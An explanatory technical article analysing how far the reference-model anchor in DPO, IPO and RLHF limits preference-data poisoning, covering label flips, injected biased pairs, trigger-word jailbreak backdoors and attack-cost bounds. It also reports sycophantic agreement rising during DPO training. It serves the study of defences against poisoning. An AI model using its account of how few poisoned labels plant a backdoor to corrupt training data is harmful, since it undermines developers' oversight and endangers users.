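# Reference-model anchoring and the robustness of preference-based alignment to poisoned data

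## What does the reference model do in preference training, and what is preference poisoning?

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a network that can continue almost any passage. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the network to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers to sample prompts. Preference training usually comes next. In this stage the model learns from comparisons, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of the product or another AI model. Much of a chat model's tone and readiness to refuse dangerous requests comes from preference training, so anyone who can corrupt the comparisons can try to change both.

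Most preference methods keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model (π_ref), and penalise the model in training for moving away from it. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes this arrangement as the de facto standard and lists InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and Anthropic's Claude as examples. Because the penalty anchors the new model to the reference model, one might hope that it also limits how far preference poisoning, the deliberate corruption of preference data, can move a model from its aligned behaviour.

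Much of the research on that hope concerns Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers still use DPO. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) had one pass of DPO after learning from a larger teacher model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead replaces DPO with reinforcement learning, so that the model trains on its current responses rather than a fixed set of old ones.

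### From comparisons to a reward

A preference dataset is a list of triples (x, y_w, y_l): a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Judges are inconsistent, so training needs some account of how the quality of two responses relates to the choice between them. The usual account is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the chance of a win depend on the gap between two scores:

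P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. DPO relies on the fact that these probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

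Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then adjust the language model π, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

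The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model produces. The second is a penalty that anchors the model to π_ref, based on the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the average log ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, taken over responses sampled from the trained model π. It is measured in nats, is zero when the two models agree, and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β converts nats into units of reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from π_ref. The paper treats π_ref as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and training as computing the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

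Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adopted the KL penalty from earlier work on dialogue and music and used it to train GPT-2 on human comparisons. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the output varied, it keeps the model within the range of text where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style. They did not list protection against malicious labellers as a reason. They also noticed that β sets the strength of the penalty but does not cap the KL. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, and for some experiments they had to adjust β during training to reach a target KL.

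The direction of the divergence also matters. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses from the reference model, so it penalises the trained model for no longer producing responses that the reference would produce. Reverse KL discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains. Reverse KL therefore seems like the right choice against poisoning, because an aligned reference model would hardly ever write a newly learned harmful answer.

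### How DPO builds the anchor into its loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps.

For any reward function r, the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula takes the reference model's probability for each response, scales it up or down according to the reward, and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. A large β keeps the result close to π_ref, while a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the response with the highest reward. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

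The second step takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Every model is therefore optimal for some reward, and the two models' probabilities determine that reward except for the term in Z(x).

The last step puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. That formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. This is particular to reverse KL; with other divergences the constant does not simply drop out, as *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) points out. What remains is a probability for each recorded choice that involves only the trained model and the reference model, and DPO trains the model to make the recorded choices as probable as it can:

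L = − average over pairs of log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Each logarithm inside the σ is a log-ratio, which measures how far training has raised or lowered one response's probability relative to the reference. The whole expression inside the σ is the margin. Training begins with π equal to π_ref, so every log-ratio and margin is zero, and each recorded choice has an implied probability of 50%. Suppose training then doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected one's. The log-ratios become +0.69 and −0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the margin is 0.14, and the implied probability of the recorded choice rises only to 53%.

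Each update raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight that depends on the margin. The weight starts at one half, falls towards zero as the model's ordering of the pair matches the label by a wide margin, and approaches one if the ordering contradicts the label by a wide margin. The loss does not distinguish honest labels from corrupted ones. If anything, a corrupted pair that contradicts everything else the model has learned gets more weight than the honest pairs.

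This loss has no KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, present only through π_ref. RLHF measures its penalty on fresh responses from the model being trained, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the dataset. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that some later methods, such as SimPO, drop the reference model.

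### Why the anchor might protect a model

The argument that the reference model protects against poisoning is roughly as follows. The reference model already refuses harmful requests, meaning it gives compliant answers very little probability. Poisoned pairs make compliance look more rewarding than it is, but the objective subtracts β times the trained model's distance from the reference model. To raise the probability of one harmful answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the trained model needs a log-ratio of about 8.5 on that answer, which at β = 0.1 takes 0.85 off its net reward whenever the answer appears. A small amount of bad data should distort the reward only a little, which should not be enough to outweigh this penalty.

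Two papers provide some support for this. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned DPO training at several values of β. They found that lower values made the models more vulnerable, which they attribute to the models having more room to move away from the starting model. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with RLHF mathematically. Their results suggest that DPO tends more strongly than RLHF to stay near the reference under attack, and that this tendency grows as the attacker's target gets further away.

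However, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from overfitting to an inaccurate reward. They are concerned with accidental errors, but a poisoned reward is also inaccurate, in a way that an adversary chose. Unintended shifts can also occur without an adversary. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model agrees with whatever the user says, more than doubled during the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

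### Kinds of bad data, and who could supply them

Many preference labels are wrong, or at least disputable, even without an attack. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a project in which labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, even after screening. People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a widely used set of preference ratings, the median annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated.

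*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard mathematical model of this, random label noise. Each label has the same probability ε, below one half, of reversing the true preference, whatever the pair contains. Two labellers who each erred independently 16% of the time would agree about 73% of the time, so the agreement figure above would fit an ε of about 0.16. This probably overestimates the error rate, since some disagreement reflects close calls and real differences of taste. Still, it is well above the 5% or less of the data that many poisoning attacks corrupt. Random errors largely cancel because they push in all directions, while an attacker's errors all push the same way.

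The most restricted kind of attack is the label flip, in which the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected responses in existing pairs. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) stress in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that the attacker can neither change the dataset's size nor write new text. The attacker can still do more harm by choosing which labels to flip. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the pairs with the most influence on DPO training and added a trigger phrase to those pairs' prompts, poisoning 0.5% of the data did about as much harm as poisoning 4–5% picked at random.

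Injecting new pairs gives the attacker more freedom. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference poisoning" for attacks of this kind. The added pairs favoured responses that mentioned a chosen company or group with a chosen sentiment, positive or negative. When these pairs amounted to 1–5% of the original data, the reward model preferred such responses to ordinary good ones in roughly 80–95% of comparisons. The language model trained with that reward model showed the bias on ordinary prompts, where anyone might notice it.

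An attacker can hide the poisoned behaviour behind a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated an annotator who appends a secret word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The trained model is meant to behave safely unless a prompt includes the word, and then to comply with harmful requests of any kind. Triggers also make poisoning easier. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that random label flips with a trigger did more damage than carefully selected flips without one. A fixed phrase is a simple pattern for the model to learn, whereas poison without a trigger has to outweigh honest labels on similar prompts.

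How realistic these attacks are depends on which parts of the data an attacker can change. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider triggered attacks less practical because the annotator must be able to edit prompts as well as label responses. But some real collection schemes allow this. In the Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, a single annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the two responses to it.

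Dataset publishers have more freedom to poison preference data, because comparisons are expensive to collect and developers often download public ones. Those comparisons may themselves come from the open internet. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of the two that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, derives its labels from Reddit votes, so Reddit voters indirectly label the data.

The weakest attacker is an ordinary user who can only choose prompts and rate the model's responses. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* and found that a few hundred such interactions were enough to plant false facts and insecure coding habits, under DPO and under KTO, a related method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the data for supervised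 fine-tuning and for preference training often come from different third parties, so separate adversaries may corrupt each stage.

### What "robust" can mean

Researchers who call a training method robust to poisoning may be talking about cost, drift or harm.

The number of corrupted pairs that an attack needs is the natural quantity to prove theorems about. Nika and colleagues fix a target model and look for the smallest number of added pairs that brings the trained model within a set distance of it; Yang and colleagues do the same for flipped labels. Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the full training set-up and can construct a pair with almost any features, so real attackers may need more pairs than their analysis implies.

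Drift is how far the trained model has moved from the reference, measured in nats of reverse KL. The anchor acts most directly on drift, at least in RLHF. But drift doesn't directly measure what people care about, since a model that has learned to write longer answers has drifted, perhaps a lot, without harming anyone.

Harm is the unwanted behaviour itself. Researchers measure it in different ways, so results from different papers are not directly comparable. Sanderson and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts to which the final model gives a harmful, compliant answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues use a reward model trained on clean data to score responses with and without the trigger, and separately have GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. Baumgärtner and colleagues count mentions of the target in the desired tone.

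The same attack can look strong or weak depending on how its success is measured. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, corrupting 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at detecting harmful text from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, but it took around 5% for the backdoor to survive into the final chat model. Theorems about how many pairs an attack needs also require careful interpretation, because they give the number needed to reach one particular target model, while an attacker who only wants harmful requests answered could accept any of a great many models.

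## How far can poisoned labels move a model that DPO anchors?

The anchor's effect can be worked out by hand in the smallest case, which has one prompt and two possible responses. Suppose the prompt is a harmful request that one response refuses and the other fulfills. The reference model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful response 0.1. Several annotators compare the two, and a share q of their labels mark the harmful response as preferred. Some of those labels may be honest mistakes and others an attacker's work, but DPO treats them alike, so only q matters.

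The share q applies to this one pair and is not the poisoning rate of the whole dataset. An attacker who corrupts 1% of a dataset may control every label on a given pair or none.

### Contested labels

Let d be the harmful response's log-ratio minus the safe one's. It starts at zero and measures, in nats, how far training has shifted the odds towards the harmful response. A label that favours the harmful response has a margin of βd, and one that favours the refusal has a margin of −βd. The average loss on the pair is therefore

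L(d) = −q log σ(βd) − (1 − q) log σ(−βd)

Its slope is β(σ(βd) − q), which is zero where σ(βd) = q. At that point the model's implied probability that the harmful response wins equals the share of labels in which it did win. Solving for the margin gives βd = log(q / (1 − q)), a result that Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, also derive. To get the trained model's odds, divide by β, exponentiate, and multiply by the reference model's odds of 1 to 9:

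harmful-to-safe odds = (1/9) × ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β)

*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for a general pair of responses. If only two responses are possible, their odds determine both probabilities. A real model can also move probability to responses outside the pair, and the formula doesn't determine how much.

The table gives the harmful response's probability after training has fully minimised the loss.

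| Share of labels favouring the harmful response (q) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula has the same form as the Bayesian update that Korbak and colleagues described, with 1/β setting how strongly the labels count as evidence. At β = 0.1, a 60–40 split in favour of the harmful response has the same effect as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring that response by 1.5 to 1, which together multiply its odds by about 58.

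To make the harmful answer the more likely of the two, an attacker needs 90% of the labels at β = 1, 75% at β = 0.5 and only about 55% at β = 0.1. These shares rise if the reference model is less likely to give the harmful answer. At a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the attacker would need about 71% of the labels at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.5. So the anchor does protect the model here, but much less at the low values of β that developers commonly use.

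An attacker who poisons fewer than half of the labels on a pair (q < 0.5) can slow the model's improvement but can't push the harmful response above its reference probability of 0.1, whatever β is. A low β helps in this case because it amplifies the preference for whichever response most of the labels favor. With 40% of the labels poisoned, the harmful response's probability falls to 0.07 at β = 1 and to 0.002 at β = 0.1.

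This is also why random label noise is a much milder problem than poisoning. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random noise at a rate ε below one half moves DPO's optimal preference probability from its true value P to P + (1 − 2P)ε, which is closer to one half but never past it. Suppose careful annotators would favour the harmful response 10% of the time, and 16% of labels are then reversed at random. The share q rises to about 0.23. At β = 1, the trained model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.01, still well under the reference model's 0.1. An attacker who flips labels in only one direction can push q past one half. From the same 10%, flipping 44% of the labels that favour the refusal brings q to one half, and any further flips make the trained model more likely than the reference model to give the harmful answer.

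### Unanimous labels

If every label favours the harmful response, q / (1 − q) is infinite, and training would eventually push the harmful probability to 1 for every β, even 10 or 100. This happens because the loss is then −log σ(βd), which keeps falling however large d gets.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this failure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats, and the KL penalty is finite, so it can't outweigh that difference. In the example, moving all the probability to the harmful response produces a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, which means a penalty of 2.3 units of reward at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 0.1. The argument that the anchor protects the model depends on a little bad data distorting the reward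 only a little, which isn't true when all the data on a pair is bad.

In principle RLHF has the same problem, since it maximises the same objective. Azar and colleagues think the problem may be less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it never fits unanimous labels exactly, so the rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. The strength of the protection depends on β, though. In the example, a reward gap of β log 9 makes the harmful answer as likely as the refusal. That gap is 2.2 at β = 1 but only 0.22 at β = 0.1, so when anchoring is weak, a reward model would have to underfit the poisoned labels severely to keep the harmful answer less likely than the refusal.

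Azar and colleagues also tested this failure numerically, training DPO for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. They used three possible responses and one label for each pair, with one response beating both others. DPO put all its probability on the winner at every penalty strength they tried. When a response instead had no wins in the data, DPO drove its probability to zero, again at every strength. They consider this second case far more common in real data, because most possible responses appear rarely or only once.

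### Why poison is often unanimous

Unanimous labels are close to the norm in real preference data, because most pairs carry a single label. The Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of responses with one preference label. With only one label, q must be 0 or 1. Even with three independent labels per pair, a response that people prefer 80% of the time would win all three about half the time.

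Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that every minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite log-ratio difference on every training pair, for any β above zero. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. They add that β can limit how fast training approaches an infinite difference but "cannot alter the final destination".

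An attacker can therefore move a singly labelled pair from q = 0 to q = 1 by flipping one label. If five people had labelled the pair and all preferred the refusal, flipping one label would give q = 0.2, and the fully trained model would still refuse more often than the reference. The attacker would have to flip three labels to make it refuse less often than the reference. Collecting several labels per pair therefore lets the anchor work as intended, but requires several times as much annotation.

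A trigger has a similar effect across a whole class of prompts. Honest annotators have no reason to type the secret word in Rando and Tramèr's attack, so almost every prompt containing it comes from the attacker. Poisoned pairs might make up 0.5% of the dataset but practically all of the pairs with triggered prompts, because the honest labels, however numerous, are on other prompts. In terms of the example, q is near 0 without the trigger and near 1 with it, and DPO can fit both.

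The anchor limits how far a label can move the model only if other labels on the same pair contradict it, so a competent attacker will poison labels that nothing contradicts.

### IPO, a loss with a finite limit

Azar and colleagues designed a replacement for DPO's loss to address this failure. They start from a family of objectives in which training maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Here p is the probability that a response from the trained model is preferred to one from the distribution that produced the data, Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and τ corresponds to DPO's β. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) gives the same optimal model as RLHF and DPO.

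With that choice of Ψ, the same increase in a response's chance of winning counts for more near 100% than near 50%. Raising the chance from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the objective, raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, and raising it to 100% adds an infinite amount. Azar and colleagues replace this Ψ with the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty is always weighed against a finite gain. They call the result Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for using IPO: DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, while IPO's preferences are bounded.

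Written for a single labelled pair, the IPO loss is

( log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2τ) )²

DPO rewards the model for pushing the two log-ratios apart without end. IPO instead sets a target distance of 1/(2τ) nats and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. In the two-response example, a share q of the labels pulls d towards 1/(2τ) and the rest pull it towards −1/(2τ), so the average loss is

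q ( d − 1/(2τ) )² + (1 − q) ( d + 1/(2τ) )²

Setting the slope to zero gives d = (2q − 1) / (2τ). With evenly split labels, d is zero and the model stays at its reference. With unanimous labels, d is 1/(2τ), which is finite.

IPO's minimiser is also linear in q, so each flipped label moves d by the same amount. Suppose an attacker already controls nine of the ten labels on a pair and flips the last one. Under IPO, d goes from 0.4/τ to 0.5/τ. Under DPO, it goes from 2.2/β to infinity, because the last honest label was all that kept it finite.

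The protection this limit gives depends heavily on τ. For unanimous poison, the harmful odds are (1/9) × e^(1/(2τ)). At τ = 1 the harmful response has a probability of 0.15, only slightly above its reference value of 0.1. The probability rises to 0.23 at τ = 0.5 and 0.94 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the limit allows a shift of 50 nats, which is too large to restrain the model in this example. Such small values are plausible in practice, since Fisch and colleagues included both 0.01 and 0.1 among the values of τ they tried when tuning IPO on a summarisation task. However, equal values of τ and β don't mean equally strong anchors, because the two methods measure reward on different scales.

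The crossover is where 1/(2τ) equals the logarithm of the reference odds. In the example that is τ ≈ 0.23, and for a reference model that complies once in 10,000 times it is τ ≈ 0.054. When τ is above the crossover, no amount of poison on the pair can make the harmful answer the more likely one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes the same condition as a drawback. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a model that fits the IPO loss perfectly still ranks it wrongly. The loss treats poisoned labels and honest corrections the same way, so a τ large enough to block a poisoned label will sometimes block a correction too. Developers use preference training to change the model, which gives them a reason to choose smaller values of τ, and these loosen the limit.

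Asadi and colleagues explain IPO's limit differently. DPO trains the model as if each label were certain, while fitting the IPO loss amounts to treating each label as about 62% likely to be right. They argue that this softening, rather than the squared loss, keeps the KL penalty from vanishing, so DPO's loss with softened labels would also have a finite limit. That limit may still be very loose. If training treats each label as 90% certain, unanimously poisoned labels have the same effect as q = 0.9 in the table above, which makes the harmful answer almost certain at β = 0.1.

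Azar and colleagues relied on mathematical analysis and simulations with three or four possible responses. They did not train a language model or study an adversary. In the simulations, IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was large, but DPO did not.

### What limits DPO in a finite training run

No training run lasts forever, so no real model reaches the infinite log-ratios that the theory predicts. How far a run gets depends on the size of its updates. Writing d now for the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the gradient of the DPO loss on a single pair is

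−β · σ(−βd) · ( ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) )

Training steps against this gradient, in which the factor σ(−βd) is a weight that shrinks as the model fits the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate when trained without this weight. The weight is also the only part of the loss that slows training on a unanimous poisoned pair, so it matters how soon it shrinks.

The DPO gradient weight, σ(−βd), falls from one half to 0.05 when βd reaches 2.9. That happens at d = 2.9 nats for β = 1, about 6 nats for β = 0.5 and about 29 nats for β = 0.1. The next table relates these figures to the example, in which a poisoned pair marks the harmful response as preferred.

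| β | Weight when the harmful response reaches 50% | d at which the weight is 0.05 | Harmful probability at that d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 29.4 | above 0.999 |

By the time the two answers are equally likely, the poisoned pair has lost most of its weight if β is 1, but only about a tenth if β is 0.1. With β at 0.1, the weight doesn't fall to 0.05 until the odds in favour of the harmful answer are several hundred billion to one. The loss therefore does almost nothing to slow the model over the range that matters, and any limit on how far it moves must come from the learning rate and the number of steps. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to curb this kind of overfitting, and Asadi and colleagues note that developers who train on hard labels often rely on it.

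The β in front of the gradient complicates things further, because it makes a low β act like a low learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, analyses the consequences. In his model, training on a pair effectively stops once βσ(−βd) falls below some tolerance t, which stands for the noise in the updates and the limited length of the run. Solving for d gives

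d = (1/β) log( β/t − 1 )

If β is below 2t, training never starts, because even the first update is too small to count. As β increases past 2t, the model's distance from its reference rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6t, then declines. So at a fixed learning rate, weakening the anchor by lowering β below about 4.6t leaves the model closer to its reference.

In the two-response example, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, a unanimous poisoned pair needs about 4.6 times as many steps to bring the harmful answer to 50% at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. If the developer raises the learning rate in proportion to 1/β to offset the smaller gradients, the pair needs fewer than half as many steps at β = 0.1 as at β = 1. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW make part of this adjustment automatically because they rescale updates. A low β is therefore dangerous mainly when updates are large enough to make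 up for the smaller gradients.

Kruzhilov's experiments on clean data are consistent with this. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent and measured d on held-out pairs. It averaged 12.3 nats at β = 0.3, in a single run, and 21.9 nats at β = 0.075. A pair at the average would have a weight of about 0.02 at β = 0.3 and 0.16 at β = 0.075, so the loss had nearly stopped moving the model at the higher β but was still moving it considerably when the run at the lower β ended. d peaked at β ≈ 0.003, far below common settings, so a larger β did move the model less over the usual range.

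A developer also can't tell from the training curve how far the model has moved from the reference. The loss depends only on the product of β and the log-ratio difference d, so halving β and doubling d leaves it unchanged. Kruzhilov found that two runs, at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, had almost identical validation losses, although one had drifted about three times as far from the reference in KL. A poisoned run could likewise have a normal loss while the model drifts far from the reference.

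Some work on DPO, such as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), aims to keep the weight from shrinking so soon. That method damps the push against rejected responses, which makes the margin grow more slowly. The paper tracks the weight on four model architectures and two preference datasets, and treats a weight that stays high as an advantage because the preferred responses keep receiving larger updates. That is reasonable when the labels are clean, but a poisoned preferred response would also keep receiving larger updates.

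### Prompts that share parameters

This arithmetic treats each prompt separately, but real models generalise across prompts. A network that learns from thousands of honest pairs to refuse requests for weapons will tend to refuse a differently worded request, even if the only label on that exact prompt is poisoned. Honest labels on similar prompts thus act somewhat like opposing labels on the poisoned pair, so its effective q may be well below 1.

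Fisch and colleagues argue that treating responses separately is more realistic than it looks, because a model has billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs to fit. Such a model can learn an exception for every poisoned pair if training continues long enough. But over the short runs typical of preference training, it will mostly learn patterns that many pairs share, and a single poisoned pair may have little effect.

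Generalisation can also help the attacker, because a model that has learned a trigger can extend the harmful behaviour to triggered prompts the attacker never wrote. The honest pairs partly counteract the poisoned ones at first, since a triggered prompt differs from an ordinary one by only a word or two. But no honest label contradicts the poisoned labels on triggered prompts, so the model can fit both sets by making its answer depend on whether the trigger is present.

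## Does an attack cost more when its target lies far from the reference model?

Nika and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which all prompts share the same parameters, unlike in the two-response example. They conclude that DPO stays closer to its reference than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the target moves farther from the reference. They ran no experiments, so the conclusion rests on their algebra, which supports only a narrower claim. Most of the resistance they find comes from an extra penalty that ordinary DPO doesn't have.

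### The model and the attacker

The theorems assume a log-linear policy. Every response has a fixed vector of features ψ(x, y), of length at most 1, and the model has one adjustable weight per feature:

π_θ(y|x) is proportional to exp( θ · ψ(x, y) )

This is roughly a network in which training adjusts only the last layer. The reference model has the same form, with weights θ_ref. For any pair, write Δ for the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves a simple margin:

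m = β (θ − θ_ref) · Δ

The learner minimises the DPO loss summed over all pairs, plus (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖². Rafailov and colleagues' DPO doesn't include this second term, which is a separate anchor that acts on parameters instead of probabilities. The term gives the loss a single finite minimum even when the labels are unanimous. Ordinary weight decay is not a substitute, because it pulls parameters towards zero instead of the reference.

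The attacker adds N preference pairs to the n clean ones so that training ends within a set tolerance of a target model with weights θ_tgt. The attack's cost is the smallest N that achieves this. The theorems assume that the attacker knows the full set-up and can add pairs with any feature difference the attack requires. In practice, the attacker would have to start from a prompt and a response and write a second response whose embedding differs from the first's by a prescribed vector.

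### The lower bound

Let D be the distance ‖θ_tgt − θ_ref‖ and t an allowance for the tolerance. The lower bound for DPO is

N ≥ 2 ⌈ (λ / 2ξ) (D − t)² ⌉ − n

where ξ ≈ 0.278 is the largest value that m / (1 + e^m) can take, and the half-brackets mean rounding up.

The reason for this form is easiest to see at the point where training stops. There the pull of all the pairs exactly balances the quadratic penalty:

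Σ β σ(−m) Δ = λ (θ − θ_ref)

Taking the dot product of both sides with (θ − θ_ref) gives

Σ m σ(−m) = λ ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

Each term on the left is a pair's margin times its DPO gradient weight. This product is small when the margin is small, and also when the margin is large, because the model has already fitted the pair and its weight has shrunk. The product peaks at 0.278, when the margin is about 1.28, so holding the model at distance D takes at least λD²/0.278 pairs.

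Clean pairs also count towards that total. The bound subtracts n because, in the best case for the attacker, all n clean pairs already pull towards the target as hard as a pair can. Nika and colleagues show that if there are no clean pairs, an attack of the same size is also sufficient, so the upper and lower bounds have the same formula. However, the bounds hold for different values of t, so their values differ slightly.

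I would not lean on t in any case.

 

The attack succeeds when the trained model's probabilities are close to the target's, but the bound measures distance in parameters, so the proof uses a constant to convert between the two. It assumes that this constant has a positive minimum over all parameters. In a softmax model, the constant can get arbitrarily close to zero, because once a response's probability is near zero or one, even large parameter changes hardly alter it. Unless the parameters stay within some bounded region, t can be as large as D, which makes the bound vacuous.

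### What the bound rules out

With λ = 1, D = 10 and t = 1, the bound is 292 pairs minus the number of clean pairs. If there are 100 clean pairs, the attacker must add at least 192. If there are 292 or more, the bound is zero or negative and sets no minimum for the attacker, and preference datasets usually hold thousands of pairs. For 10,000 clean pairs, the bound is positive only when D exceeds about 54.

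Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be vacuous. They argue that real targets often differ greatly from the reference, so assuming the required distance is not restrictive. That may be true, but they don't estimate D for any actual model or attack.

Their upper bound, the number of pairs that is certainly enough, leaves a very wide gap. Ignoring the tolerance, it is about

(nβ + λ) × ‖θ_tgt − θ_clean‖ × (3‖θ_tgt‖ + ‖θ_ref‖) / ξ

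where θ_clean is what the learner would reach without the attack. Suppose there are 10,000 clean pairs, β is 0.1, λ is 1, θ_ref is zero, and the target has length 10 and lies 10 from θ_clean. The upper bound is then about 1.1 million pairs, while the lower bound is below zero.

The lower bound also doesn't depend on β, which only affects the attacker's best choice of pairs. To hold the model at distance 9 with a margin of 1.28 per pair, the attacker needs feature differences of length 0.14 at β = 1 and 1.4 at β = 0.1. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so their differences have length at most 2, and below β ≈ 0.07 the ideal pair doesn't exist. At β = 0.01 the best available pairs are so weak that the attack takes about 990 of them instead of 292. Within this model, a lower β can therefore increase the number of pairs the attack needs, because it weakens the data's influence while leaving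 the quadratic penalty unchanged.

Without the penalty, distance alone doesn't increase the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs. Suppose λ is zero, as in plain DPO, and there are no clean pairs. The attacker adds the same comparison three times, with two labels favouring the target's side and one against it. Training converges where the implied probability of the target's side is two thirds, which is a margin of log 2. Training that starts at the reference moves only along the comparison's feature difference, Δ, so the model reaches the target exactly if Δ points towards it and has the right length. For a target ten times further away, Δ must be one tenth as long, but the attacker still needs only three pairs.

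### The comparison with RLHF

Nika and colleagues compare the two methods by dividing their lower bound on the number of pairs needed to attack DPO by an upper bound for RLHF. An attack on DPO therefore needs at least κ times as many pairs as an attack on RLHF, where κ is the result of that division. They describe κ as growing with the distance between the target and the reference model.

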